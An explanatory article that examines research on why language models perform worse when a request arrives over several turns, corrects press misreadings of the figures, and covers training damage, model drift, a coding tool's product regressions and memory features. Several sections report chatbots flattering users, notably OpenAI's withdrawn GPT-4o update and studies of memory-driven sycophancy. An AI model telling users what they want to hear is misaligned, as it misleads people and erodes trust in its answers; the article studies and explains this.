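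The table also shows that the drop in score varied widely by task. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 62 points on Actions, where it had to write commands for other software, but only 9 on captions. Someone who used it only for commands would think it handled conversations much worse than someone who used it only for captions.

### What 112% doesn't mean

Windows Central reported in its headline that reliability fell "by 112%". Reliability is 100 minus unreliability, so when unreliability rises from about 24 to 50, reliability falls from about 76 to 50, or by roughly a third.

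The paper's own wording may have contributed to the error. Laban and colleagues write that they use "reliability and unreliability interchangeably", since each follows from the other. But the two don't change by the same percentage. If a bus goes from being late one day in ten to two days in ten, its lateness doubles, but its punctuality falls only from 90% to 80%.

The 112% isn't a rise in errors either. 112.ua reported that the error rate more than doubled, but also that success fell from 90% to 65%. Failures would then rise from 10% to 35%, an increase of 250%. A 112% rise in errors, from 10% to about 21%, would have left the success rate at about 79%.

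The results table shows that "twice as many errors" is too low. On the pass-or-fail tasks, the average failure rate across all fifteen models more than tripled, from 16% to 51%, a larger increase than the 112% in the headlines. GPT-4.1's failures rose about sixfold, from 6% to 37%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's about elevenfold, from 4% to 47%. The multiples are largest for the best models because they failed rarely to begin with.

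These rates count only conversations in which the model never gave a correct answer, so they leave out wrong answers that came before a right one.

### "Not dumber, only less reliable"

According to articles by Windows Central and ypyl, the models had become less consistent but not less capable. That correction is closer to the paper than "dumber" is, but it relies on the aptitude measure, which can miss a very large loss.

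Four of the six tasks are pass-or-fail, so each run scores either 0 or 100. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of the ten results for one task, which depends only on the two highest. Two successes in ten are therefore enough for an aptitude of 100.

A model might solve a task nine times out of ten when it gets everything in one message, but only twice out of ten when the details come in pieces. Its average score would fall from 90 to 20, but its aptitude would be 100 in both cases. The usual ways of calculating a percentile all give 100 for two successes in ten runs, though they give different results for one.

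In a milder version of the same thing, in the paper's Appendix E, Laban and colleagues imagine a model that attempts ten tasks ten times each. In FULL it always solves nine and never solves the tenth, for an average of 90. They then describe three ways the SHARDED average could be 60. The last row of the table below applies the same rules to a much worse set of results, which isn't in the paper.

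| Condition | Results on the ten tasks | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FULL | 9 always solved, 1 never | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| SHARDED, only aptitude falls | 6 always solved, 4 never | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| SHARDED, only reliability falls | 9 solved six or seven times in ten, 1 never | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| SHARDED, both fall | 3 always solved, 5 solved six times in ten, 2 never | 60 | 80 | 60 |
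| SHARDED, a much worse case | 9 solved twice in ten, 1 never | 18 | 90 | 90 |

The researchers attribute the entire drop from 90 to 60 in the third row to reliability, because aptitude hasn't changed. By the same reasoning, the entire drop from 90 to 18 in the last row would also be due to reliability. Unreliability is the same in both rows, too. For a pass-or-fail task, it is 100 for any number of successes from two to eight, and only the average shows how many there were.

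The "50-point gap" is an average across tasks. The score on a single pass-or-fail task can't change by 50 points between runs, because each run scores either 0 or 100. The average is near 50 because scores on many tasks vary by the full 100 points, while scores on others hardly vary.

#### How much the measure misses in practice

The real results are less extreme than two successes in ten. The mean in SHARDED, 39.6, is almost exactly halfway between the 10th percentile (14.6) and the 90th (64.5), which suggests that the models succeeded roughly half the time on tasks where the outcome varied. If they had usually solved those tasks only once or twice, the mean would be close to the 10th percentile. A success rate of about half is still far below the 94% that GPT-4.1, for example, achieved on the pass-or-fail tasks in FULL.

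Aptitude also fell for all fifteen models, by 6 to 17 points. Laban and colleagues write that it "degrades in a non-significant way", but they report no statistical test for this and probably mean that the loss is small compared with the rise in unreliability. A fall in every model is unlikely to be chance. On the pass-or-fail tasks, a loss of aptitude means that a model could solve some tasks at least occasionally from a single message, but almost never over several messages.

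The scoring rule probably makes this loss look smaller than it is. When a task is split into five shards, a model can make up to fifty attempts at it over ten conversations, compared with ten in FULL, and it needs to be right in only two of those conversations to get an aptitude of 100.

The correction is wrong for OLMo, which performed much worse but was about as inconsistent as before. Its unreliability rose from 47 to 48, while its aptitude fell by 17 points and its average score by more than half.

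#### Some of the inconsistency comes from the simulated user

In FULL, all ten runs of a task start from the same message. In SHARDED, a program simulates the user and words its messages a little differently each time. It may also reveal the details in a different order. Part of the extra variation could therefore come from the simulated user.

Laban and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that helps to estimate how much of the inconsistency comes from the simulated user. They took 40 of the tasks and two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and reduced the randomness of the simulated user's wording while leaving the tested model at its normal setting. With the user's randomness at its minimum, unreliability fell from 41 to 36 for GPT-4o and from 50 to 39 for GPT-4o-mini. In FULL, it was 18 for GPT-4o and 16 for GPT-4o-mini. The simulated user's randomness therefore accounts for some of the inconsistency,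 but most of the gap between the two conditions remains when that randomness is minimized.

Real users vary their wording too, so this isn't a flaw if the aim is to predict what people will experience. But it means that "unreliability" in SHARDED describes the whole conversation, not only the model.

### What the scores show about ability

The aptitude measure is weak evidence that the models kept their abilities, but the comparison between CONCAT and SHARDED is much stronger. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 98% of the Actions tasks when it got the shards together in one message and 36% when it got them one at a time. Its weights were the same in both cases, and the 98% score shows it could write the commands, so the 62-point difference can't come from a loss of that ability.

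But following a request as it develops is also an ability. It involves noticing that something is missing, dropping an early guess when a new detail contradicts it, and keeping track of what the other person has said. People would consider an assistant bad at part of the job if it could fill a complete written order but regularly got the same order wrong when a customer explained it bit by bit. In that sense the SHARDED scores do measure competence, and all fifteen models had much less of it than their FULL scores suggest. Calling this a reliability problem describes the pattern of the failures but doesn't show that the models have the skill and fail to use it.

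The scores can't settle that question, because they record only whether an answer was right. A model might fail five runs out of ten because it handles such conversations poorly and sometimes gets lucky, or because it handles them well unless it makes a mistake early on. The average, aptitude and unreliability scores would be the same in both cases. Telling them apart requires examining the conversations themselves.

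For a chatbot user, the average is the most useful of the three measures. Aptitude describes what a person could get by having the same conversation ten times and keeping one of the best results, but most people have it only once, and choosing a good result requires being able to recognize one. With GPT-4.1, a user's chance of getting a correct database query would have been 93% if they had put everything in one message and 46% if they had explained it in stages.

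## Why models lose their way within one conversation, and why a new one helps

To explain the low scores, Laban and colleagues examined the logs of their SHARDED conversations, in which the model received the details of a task one at a time. Four patterns tended to accompany failure: early answers, answers that grew as the conversation went on, neglect of the middle turns, and long replies. The researchers only observed these patterns, so the logs can't show which ones caused the failures. Other teams have since deleted or rewritten parts of such conversations to find out.

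### Four patterns in the logs

A model that answers before it has all the details must fill in the rest with assumptions. On four of the six tasks, the models nearly always attempted an answer in the first turn, so Laban and colleagues could compare early and late answers only on Code and Math. The average score was 30.9 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. For GPT-4o, the averages were 36.0 and 90.4. Models that answered early scored lower even though the scoring counts the best answer in a conversation, which gives them more tries. But the two groups contain different problems, which may explain some of the gap.

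The researchers call the second pattern "answer bloat". On the Code, Database and Summary tasks, a model's first answer was about as long as its answer to the complete request, but each further attempt was longer on average. Final answers were 20% to 300% longer than single-turn ones. Laban and colleagues think the models kept parts of earlier attempts that they should have removed when they received new details. Even correct programs averaged 850 characters, compared with 668 in FULL, the single-message version. The February articles reported that chatbots' replies were 20% to 300% longer, but the researchers measured only the answer itself, such as a block of code, without the surrounding explanation.

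The evidence that models neglect the middle turns of a conversation comes from the Summary task, where each turn adds two documents and the model has to cite its sources. After two turns, the citations were split almost evenly between the first pair of documents and the second. After eight turns, 20% of citations went to the newest pair and only 8% each to the pairs from the second and third turns, compared with about 12% per pair in an even split. Researchers had already found that models tend to neglect the middle of a single long text. The summary conversations were much longer than the others in the study, so the neglect may matter less in a five-message exchange.

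For the fourth pattern, Laban and colleagues sorted each model's ten conversations about each task by the average length of the model's replies. The two with the shortest replies scored 40.7 on average, and the two with the longest scored 35.6. The difference was largest on Code (55.3 against 42.5), but on Actions the conversations with the shortest replies scored lowest. The researchers suggest that long replies contain more assumptions, which the model later confuses with what the user asked for.

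This comparison is fairer than the one on early answers, because the model and the task stay the same. But some conversations may have had long replies because they were failing. A correct answer usually ends the conversation, so failed conversations have more late turns, and late answers tend to be longer.

### A wrong number that stayed in the context

Laban and colleagues illustrate the problem with a conversation in which Llama 3.1 8B had to work out a calorie total. In its first reply, the model described four pastries that had nothing to do with the task. It kept updating their figures as real details arrived, and its final answer gave the calories for the mini blueberry muffins alone, which was half of the calculation.

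*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar conversation with the arithmetic shown. Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, is asked to work out how much John earns by selling planks cut from a tree. The problem comes from the same collection of split-up math problems.

| New detail from the user | The model's calculation | A direct calculation |
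|---|---|---|
| The tree is 80 feet tall | Assumes a cylinder 10 inches across, with a volume of 44.2 cubic feet | 80 feet |
| John can use 80% of it | 35.4 cubic feet | 64 feet |
| John cuts it into 4-foot logs | 2.17 cubic feet per log, so 16.3 logs | 16 logs |
| Each log makes 5 planks | 81.5 planks | 80 planks |
| Each plank sells for $1.20 | $97.80 | $96 |

The user never mentioned a diameter or asked about volume. The made-up diameter would have done no harm by itself, because it cancels out when the model divides one volume by another. But the model gave the cylinder's volume as 44.2 cubic feet, when it is about 43.6. It made this error in its reply to the first detail in the table, and each later reply started from the previous reply's number. Nothing in the user's later messages was wrong or unclear.

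Huang and colleagues then replaced the model's earlier replies with a placeholder and left the user's messages unchanged. The same model now answered $96. Across a larger set of these math problems, removing the earlier replies recovered only part of the lost performance.

### How much harm the earlier replies do

The broadest test of this explanation, *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), covers all six of the study's tasks and five models. The researchers took 2,973 finished SHARDED conversations, replaced every earlier model reply with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. If earlier replies were the main problem, scores should have risen most of the way back to the FULL level.

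Scores rose by 2.7 points out of 100 on average, while the gap between FULL and SHARDED was 14 to 22 points, depending on the model. The effect varied widely by task. Scores on Actions rose by 22 points, but scores on Code fell by 13, perhaps because an earlier draft of a program is often worth keeping. On the pass-or-fail tasks, 303 of the 595 conversations that had failed now succeeded, while 195 of the 1,329 that had succeeded now failed.

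Li and colleagues also took conversations in which the model had failed a task it could do from a single message, and replaced one reply at a time. In 48% of the pass-or-fail cases, at least one of these replacements turned the failure into a success. Some of that is luck, since they tried about six replies per conversation and repeated runs sometimes gave different results. To check, they regenerated 40 conversations with and without the replacements, and the edited versions still scored about 8 points higher. Most individual replacements made no difference.

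A single bad reply can ruin a conversation, as in the tree example. But deleting all of a model's replies removes useful work along with the mistakes, and on average recovers only a small part of the loss.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a related effect in long step-by-step tasks. Models made more mistakes when the context contained their earlier mistakes, and the length of the text didn't fully explain the increase. Larger models were no better, but the effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before answering. In the experiment by Laban and colleagues, the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance as the others. If the Qwen3 result carries over to these two models, earlier mistakes in the context can't fully explain their decline.

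### Testing "the longer you talk"

According to the Windows Central headline, chatbots get dumber "the longer you talk to them". Laban and colleagues separately tested the effect of the number of messages, using 31 tasks that were each split into eight shards. GPT-4o merged each task's shards into seven, then six, and so on down to two, changing the wording as little as possible. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini then attempted every version ten times, including one that gave all the details in a single message.

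Both models already had slightly lower aptitude and much higher unreliability when a task was split across two messages, and splitting it further, up to eight, made little difference. If length had caused the decline, the results should have worsened steadily as messages were added. The experiment is small, but it varies only how finely the details of the same tasks are divided.

Models can also work over several turns without doing worse. In an extra experiment, the same two models translated ten-sentence German documents into English. In SHARDED, they received two sentences per turn and had to translate everything so far. From FULL to SHARDED, the scores, which measure overlap with a reference translation, hardly changed for GPT-4o-mini (41.7 to 42.1) and rose for GPT-4o (35.9 to 40.9).

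These conversations had five turns, as many as the snowball problem would take. But a new pair of German sentences rarely changes the correct translation of the earlier ones, whereas the detail that the snowballs melt changes the whole answer. Laban and colleagues conclude that models can avoid getting lost when they can complete each part of a task separately. They add that the score may miss problems that only show up across a whole document.

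Together, the two experiments suggest that the large drop came from scattering requirements that all affect one answer, not from length alone. Length may still do some harm. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted 414 of the tasks and tested eight models. Spreading the details over several messages lowered accuracy by 36.3 points, and adding two messages that asked about a detail the user had already given, without changing it, lowered accuracy by another 4.4 points.

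Chen and colleagues also tested four of the models with as many as four such pairs of messages, which lowered accuracy by 8.1 points in total. When the user instead proposed a change and withdrew it four times, accuracy fell by 20.8 points. Many of the new mistakes after a withdrawn proposal contained what the user had rejected. The content of the extra messages therefore matters more than their number, but "the longer you talk" does describe a real, smaller effect.

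Huang and colleagues also tested whether the content of earlier replies matters apart from their length. They took 96 replies that an automated judge had flagged for wrongly carrying something over from earlier in a conversation. When they replaced the earlier replies with random encyclopedia passages of the same length, the judge flagged none of the model's new replies. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the passages contained no mistaken assumptions for the model to carry over.

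Li and colleagues controlled for length better. On 264 conversations, they compared a single "Acknowledged" with the word repeated to the length of the original reply. Scores rose by 6.9 points with the short version and 6.8 with the long one, so the benefit didn't come from making the conversation shorter.

### Is it a misunderstanding?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, accept that scores drop but dispute the explanation. They consider it reasonable for a model to answer an incomplete request provisionally, because developers train models to be helpful and users often want an answer immediately. In their view, the trouble starts when the model takes the user's next short message as approval of its assumptions, when the user meant it as a correction.

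They divide the probability of a given reply R, after a conversation C, into two factors for each thing the user might want, I:

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C)

Liu and colleagues argue that over several turns, a model stays about as good at doing a task once the task is clear, but gets much worse at working out from the conversation what the task is.

To test this, the researchers had a second model, the "mediator", rewrite each conversation as one complete request. The model under test saw only that request. The mediator followed a short list of rules that another model had derived by comparing failed conversations with the original instructions. With GPT-4o-mini, the average score on the four pass-or-fail tasks rose from 53.6 to 73.9, compared with 86.9 with the original instructions. Adding a summary of the conversation raised the score only to 54.7, and a memory tool that stores facts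 and looks them up raised it to 56.5. Reminding the model of the facts thus helped much less than combining them into a clear request.

Liu and colleagues go further and argue that the conversation lacks the information needed to tell what the user wants, so neither larger models nor better training could close the gap. That doesn't fit the experiment, in which a failed conversation ends up containing every detail. The mediator couldn't have written good requests without those details.

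Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) also provide direct evidence that training helps. In *Found in Conversation*, they trained small models to answer over several turns the way the same models answered complete requests. The trained models reached 92% to 100% of their single-turn performance without learning from any stronger model. This supports the narrower claim by Liu and colleagues that the models could already do the tasks. It also suggests that the untrained models partly lacked the skill of following a scattered request.

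Flaws in the experiment could also explain part of the drop. Liu and colleagues object that Laban and colleagues revealed the details in a random order, but the simulated user in the original study chose whichever detail fitted best. Even when Liu and colleagues put the details in a logical order for their own tests, GPT-4o-mini lost 33 points.

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) raises a stronger objection. The simulated user sometimes changes the meaning of a detail when rewording it, or leaves out something essential, and the model then fails because the task has become impossible. CONCAT can't detect these errors, but Laban and colleagues found far too few of them in their manual check to explain most of the drop.

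Rewording may matter more in systems that look up documents before they answer. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports that some of these systems lost accuracy as soon as the researchers reworded a question as conversational clues. Others found the right documents but failed to use them over several turns. The causes of the same drop in scores can evidently differ from system to system.

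### Repeating the details and reducing randomness

Laban and colleagues tried two ways of reminding models what the user had said. In RECAP, the conversation runs as in SHARDED, then a final message repeats everything the user said earlier. In SNOWBALL, every message repeats the earlier details and adds a new one. The scores are averages over Code, Database, Actions and Math.

| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
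|---|---|---|
| FULL: original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| CONCAT: all shards in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| SHARDED: one shard at a time | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| SNOWBALL: earlier details repeated in every message | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| RECAP: all details repeated in a final message | 66.5 | 76.6 |

RECAP, which repeats all the user's earlier messages once at the end of the conversation, recovered about half of the performance GPT-4o had lost. SNOWBALL, which repeats them at every turn, recovered less than a fifth. RECAP is less realistic because a program can't know which message will be the user's last.

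RECAP and CONCAT both give the model all the details in one message, but in RECAP that message comes after the earlier exchange. GPT-4o scored 76.6 in RECAP and 90.9 in CONCAT, even though RECAP gave it an extra attempt after those in the original conversation. A few of the repeated details may have been garbled, since RECAP uses the simulated user's wording. Still, the difference suggests that a clear restatement doesn't fully cancel the effect of the earlier exchange.

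In the 40-task experiment that varied the simulated user's randomness, the researchers also tried to make the tested models more consistent by lowering their temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each word. At zero, a model should always pick the most probable next word. In FULL, lowering the temperature reduced GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8. In SHARDED, unreliability was still about 30 for both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero.

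Even at temperature zero, a model isn't fully predictable in practice, because small rounding differences in the hardware can change which word ranks highest. One different word usually matters little in a single answer, but in a conversation it becomes part of the context for the next reply, so two runs that began almost identically can end very differently.

### Starting again

If a conversation isn't working and there is time, Laban and colleagues recommend starting a new one with the same information. They also recommend first putting all the requirements into one message. To save effort, a user can ask the chatbot to "consolidate everything I've told you so far" and paste the result into the new chat. The researchers mention that some users of Cursor, a programming tool built on language models, already start new conversations as often as they can.

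The researchers didn't test this advice on conversations that had gone wrong. They based it on the high CONCAT score, but they had prepared and checked those combined requests in advance. The closest test is the mediator experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which a model wrote the combined request from the conversation, and the model under test started without the old exchange. That recovered about 60% of GPT-4o-mini's loss, so the advice should help, but probably not enough to restore the full single-turn score.

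A new chat can help for two reasons. It leaves behind the wrong assumptions in the old context, and it gives the model another random try, which may go better. If the first conversation had done the model lasting damage, the new chat would start with the same damage, and rewriting the request wouldn't remove it. The improvement makes sense if the model's weights stayed the same and the problem was either in the text of the old conversation or bad luck.

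Text pasted into a new conversation can carry over the old mistakes, however. A summary of the conversation about the tree might list a diameter of 10 inches as a fact, so it helps to delete anything the user didn't say. Huang and colleagues describe a real ChatGPT user whose program was supposed to keep a population of ten individuals. One attempted fix left two, the next left eight, and the one after that left two again. The user gave up and asked for a text, including the code, to paste into a new conversation. According to Huang and colleagues, the model had been adjusting the same two numbers without checking the function that produced the offspring. That function was still in the code, so a new chat would have had a better chance if the user had described what the program should do and left out the failed repairs.

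## What it would take for a model to get dumber for good

A new conversation discards the text of the old one, so a decline that continues after a restart must come from something stored elsewhere. That could be the model's weights, the settings and software that a company puts around the model, or notes that a chatbot keeps about one user. The researchers at Microsoft and Salesforce changed none of these, but in other cases changes to each of them have made models worse or more flattering, or made people suspect a decline.

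Lasting degradation here means a decline that persists in new conversations because the model or its stored data has changed. It isn't necessarily permanent, since companies and users can often reverse the change.

What people type into a chatbot can affect its weights, but only indirectly. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that ChatGPT improves "by further training on the conversations people have with it", unless users opt out. A muddled conversation could harm other people's chats only if the company trained a new version on it, failed to notice any damage, and released the result.

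### Training on popular posts

Further training can damage a model. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) showed this in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* by training models on posts from Twitter, now X. "Brain rot" is slang for what endless trivial content supposedly does to people's minds, and the researchers tested whether the same content harms language models.

The researchers drew on a million public posts from 2021 to 2023 and defined junk in two ways. The first used only a post's length and popularity. Junk posts were under 30 tokens long and had more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes, while comparison posts were over 100 tokens long and had no reactions. Each group contained about 1.2 million tokens. For the second, GPT-4o-mini sorted posts by quality and marked clickbait, conspiracy theories and exaggerated claims as junk. Its labels matched those of three graduate students 76% of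 the time.

Xing and colleagues then trained copies of four small, freely available models, one from Meta and three from Alibaba, on junk or on the comparison posts. Afterwards they gave every copy a short course of instruction tuning, which is training on example requests and answers. With Meta's Llama 3 8B they also tried mixtures. These are its results under the first definition:

| Test | No posts | Comparison posts only | Half junk | Junk only |
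|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions, answered step by step | 77.2 | 72.1 | 69.3 | 57.2 |
| Finding and using information in long texts | 93.9 | 89.7 | 80.0 | 71.0 |
| Picking out the commonest words in a long text | 91.8 | 83.7 | 61.8 | 52.3 |
| Risk score on harmful requests (lower is better) | 61.4 | 68.0 | 89.0 | 88.8 |

Even the comparison posts did some harm, so the effect of junk is the gap between the second and fourth columns of numbers, which is 15 points on the science questions. The first three scores fall as the share of junk rises, which is good evidence that the junk caused the decline.

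Losses were smaller under the second definition, about 9 points on the science questions and 8 on long texts, and they almost vanished when a fifth of the training text came from better posts. This matters for real products because companies don't train chatbots on junk alone. Xing and colleagues report the effect in larger models too, but they didn't test any commercial chatbot.

#### Could retraining repair the damage?

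In most of its wrong science answers, the model had skipped some or all of its reasoning. After junk training, it gave no reasoning in 84% of its failures. Perhaps it had only picked up the habit of answering as briefly as a popular post. To test this, the researchers showed the model a critique of its reasoning and had it try again. It made even more errors when it wrote the critiques itself. After six rounds of critiques from GPT-4o-mini, it skipped about as little reasoning as the original model. But GPT-4o-mini also supplied some of the missing logic and facts, so this doesn't prove that the model's own ability was intact.

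They also tried to undo the damage with more training, using up to 50,000 instruction examples, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk, and, separately, up to 2.4 million tokens of ordinary web text. The best results were still 17.3 points below the original model on the science questions, 9 points below on long texts and 17.4 points worse on harmful requests. If the starting point is the same as in the table, retraining recovered about 14 of the 23 points lost on long texts, but only about 3 of the 20 lost on science. More or better training might recover the rest, but nobody has shown that for these models.

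The original Llama 3 8B did not change, because training a copy doesn't alter the original file. A company in this position could go back to the earlier version if it noticed the problem. Only people using the damaged copy would be affected, but in every conversation.

The Ukrainian site dev.ua based its article about memes making AI 23% dumber on this experiment. It referred to "several popular chatbots", but the researchers trained copies of small models on a fixed set of old posts and didn't select any posts for being memes. The 23% may come from an earlier version of the paper, since the current version reports a 21% drop on the science questions. "Dumber" is still a fairer word here than in the February 2026 headlines, because the training changed these models and they did worse on the same questions.

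### When users reward flattery

Of these cases, an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, comes closest to people making a chatbot worse. OpenAI withdrew the update in April 2025. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It praised them too much, and it also confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In one stage of training, a model writes replies to sample messages, the company scores the replies, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. The scores combine several signals, such as whether a reply is correct and whether it is safe. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, and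 OpenAI believes that this signal, together with other changes in the update, weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

OpenAI's update had reached all its users by Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, quoted in Willison (2025), OpenAI admitted it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

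So people did contribute to the change through their ratings, but no single conversation changed the model, and OpenAI decided how much the ratings should count. The company writes that interpreting feedback correctly is its responsibility.

A model can also become more flattering without losing ability. One that calls a hopeless business plan brilliant may still be able to list the plan's flaws when asked. The update made flattering replies more likely, but it didn't necessarily remove the knowledge needed for critical ones. OpenAI's tests before the release, which cover mathematics and programming among other things, "generally looked good", and the users who tried the model early liked it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

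OpenAI published no scores with this account, so outsiders can't check that the model's ability was unaffected. The distinction is also little help to someone who has invested in the business plan, because the chatbot still gave them a bad answer, regardless of how it might have answered a more skeptical question.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

Researchers had already argued about ability and behavior in the summer of 2023, when many users were convinced that ChatGPT was getting worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They asked both versions whether each of 500 numbers was prime and told them to reason step by step. GPT-4's score fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June.

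Fortune covered this result in Confino's *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple math problem...* (2023), and Scientific American ran the headline *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Neither headline mentions that the older and cheaper GPT-3.5 improved on the same questions, from 7.4% to 86.8%.

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, found that the test was flawed because all 500 numbers were prime. Without doing any arithmetic, a program could have scored 100% by always answering "yes" or zero by always answering "no". When they added 500 numbers that weren't prime, they found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "not prime". In one reply they quote, the March version lists every divisor it needs to try, then states that none of them works,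 but shows no division. GPT-4's usual guess had changed, but it hadn't lost the ability to recognize primes, because in most cases it had never checked whether the numbers were prime.

The other big drop was in programming, where the share of answers that ran as submitted fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, and the automatic checker rejected them. Chen, Zaharia and Zou hadn't tested whether the code worked without the marks. On a set of visual puzzles, the June version did about 2 points better than the March one.

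Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we should expect this. Models acquire their abilities in a very expensive first round of training that companies don't repeat, while later, cheaper rounds mostly shape behavior. That explains the prime number results well, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will keep its abilities. In the brain rot experiment, more training of the first kind on a small amount of bad text damaged Llama 3.

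They also concede that users may have had good reason to complain. If a carefully worded request stops working after an update, it is little comfort that another wording would still work. Developers could return to an earlier dated version, but OpenAI kept those available for only a few months.

### Worse for weeks without new weights

In spring 2026, programmers complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had gotten worse, and they turned out to be right. An AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called it "unusable for complex engineering tasks" (Fortune, 2026). The Decoder compared the complaints to those of 2023, when users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber" and the company denied any significant change.

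This time the company confirmed the problem. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* lists three causes:

- From 4 March to 7 April, the tool's default setting gave the models less time to think.
- From 26 March to 10 April, a bug affected sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. At every later turn, the software deleted the model's earlier reasoning, so the model no longer had a record of why it was doing what it was doing.
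- From 16 to 20 April, the standing instructions told the models to keep most final replies under 100 words. That lowered the score on one of Anthropic's tests by 3%.

All three were changes to the product. Developers who used the same models directly, without Claude Code or its related tools, saw no decline, so the weights can't have been responsible. For users of the tool, however, the first and third changes caused lasting degradation. It was present at the start of every new session, however clearly the user wrote, until Anthropic reversed the changes. The second, a bug, affected only the session in which it started.

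Anthropic took more than a month to fix all the faults, partly because its staff and tests couldn't reproduce them at first. To tell such a fault from a conversation that has gone wrong, a user can give the same complete request in several new chats. If the results are consistently worse than they used to be, the conversation isn't the cause.

### What a chatbot remembers about one person

Memory is the only way a person's conversations can make their later ones worse without the company deciding anything. Many chatbots save notes about their users, such as a job, a diet or an opinion, and software adds them to the context of later chats. The model's weights don't change, and other users aren't affected.

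Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), researchers at Penn State and MIT, studied the effect on agreeableness in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. They had 38 students at American colleges use a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks. Each student sent 90 messages on average, all in one continuous conversation. The researchers produced a short memory profile from each conversation.

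They then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Forum users had judged the person to be in the wrong in every case. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong. GPT-4o classified the replies, and its labels matched the majority verdict of three human judges about four times in five.

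| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with the full conversation | Change with the memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

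For three of the models, a short profile of the student had a much larger effect than the whole conversation it came from. The profile came with an instruction to personalize the reply, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the information about the student. Three models also became more agreeable when the researchers added conversations that had nothing to do with the student (Llama 4 Scout by 15 points), so the effect doesn't come only from models learning what their users like to hear.

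The researchers couldn't access the memory features of commercial chatbots, so they had to build the profiles themselves. Their figures may therefore not apply to ChatGPT or Gemini as people use them. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI writes that memory had made flattery worse in some cases, but that the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

#### From agreement to wrong answers

Memory can also make answers less accurate. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) generated conversations in which a user holds a mistaken belief, ran them through three commercial memory services, and then asked a related question. On science and medicine, GPT-5.2 answered 87.9% of questions correctly without context and about 86% with saved notes. On moral questions that most people would answer the same way, it scored 94.8% without context, 89.7% with the full conversation,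 and 55.7% with notes from the memory service Mem0. Guessing would score about 50%.

Bensal and colleagues mainly blame the way the services shorten a conversation into saved notes. The notes tend to record what the user believes and omit the assistant's objections, so they pull the model toward whatever the user said, true or false. If the user admitted the mistake during the conversation, far fewer answers went wrong afterwards. When the user had been right and the model wrong, the model used the notes to correct most of its answers to the moral questions.

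Some newer assistants write and reorganize such notes on their own. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who insists that throwing things away is never right and recommends a method called Sentimental Archiving. In a new chat, the user asks for a decluttering guide for a client, and the assistant advises the client to catalog every item. Across sixteen models, later answers relied on the user's claim 68.1% of the time if the assistant had saved it and 35.6% of the time if it hadn't.

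The assistants chose what to save, so they may have saved the claims they would have accepted anyway. But when the researchers firmly instructed one model not to save anything, its failures fell to the level of runs without a note, which suggests that the notes contribute to the failures. Newer models did better. The failure rate was 13% to 15% for GPT-6-Sol, depending on the software around it, and 53% to 71% for GPT-5.5.

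Opening a new chat, the usual remedy for a conversation that has gone wrong, doesn't remove a saved note. The user has to delete the note or turn memory off. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. Even a temporary chat can use existing memories, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, unless the user chooses the unpersonalized version before sending the first message.

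### The survey about people's thinking

A year before the headlines about chatbots, a different Microsoft study had produced headlines about people getting dumber. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who use AI in office work and similar jobs. Lee is at Carnegie Mellon University and the other six authors are at Microsoft. The participants described 936 tasks and reported whether they had thought critically about each one and how much effort it took. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in themselves reported more.

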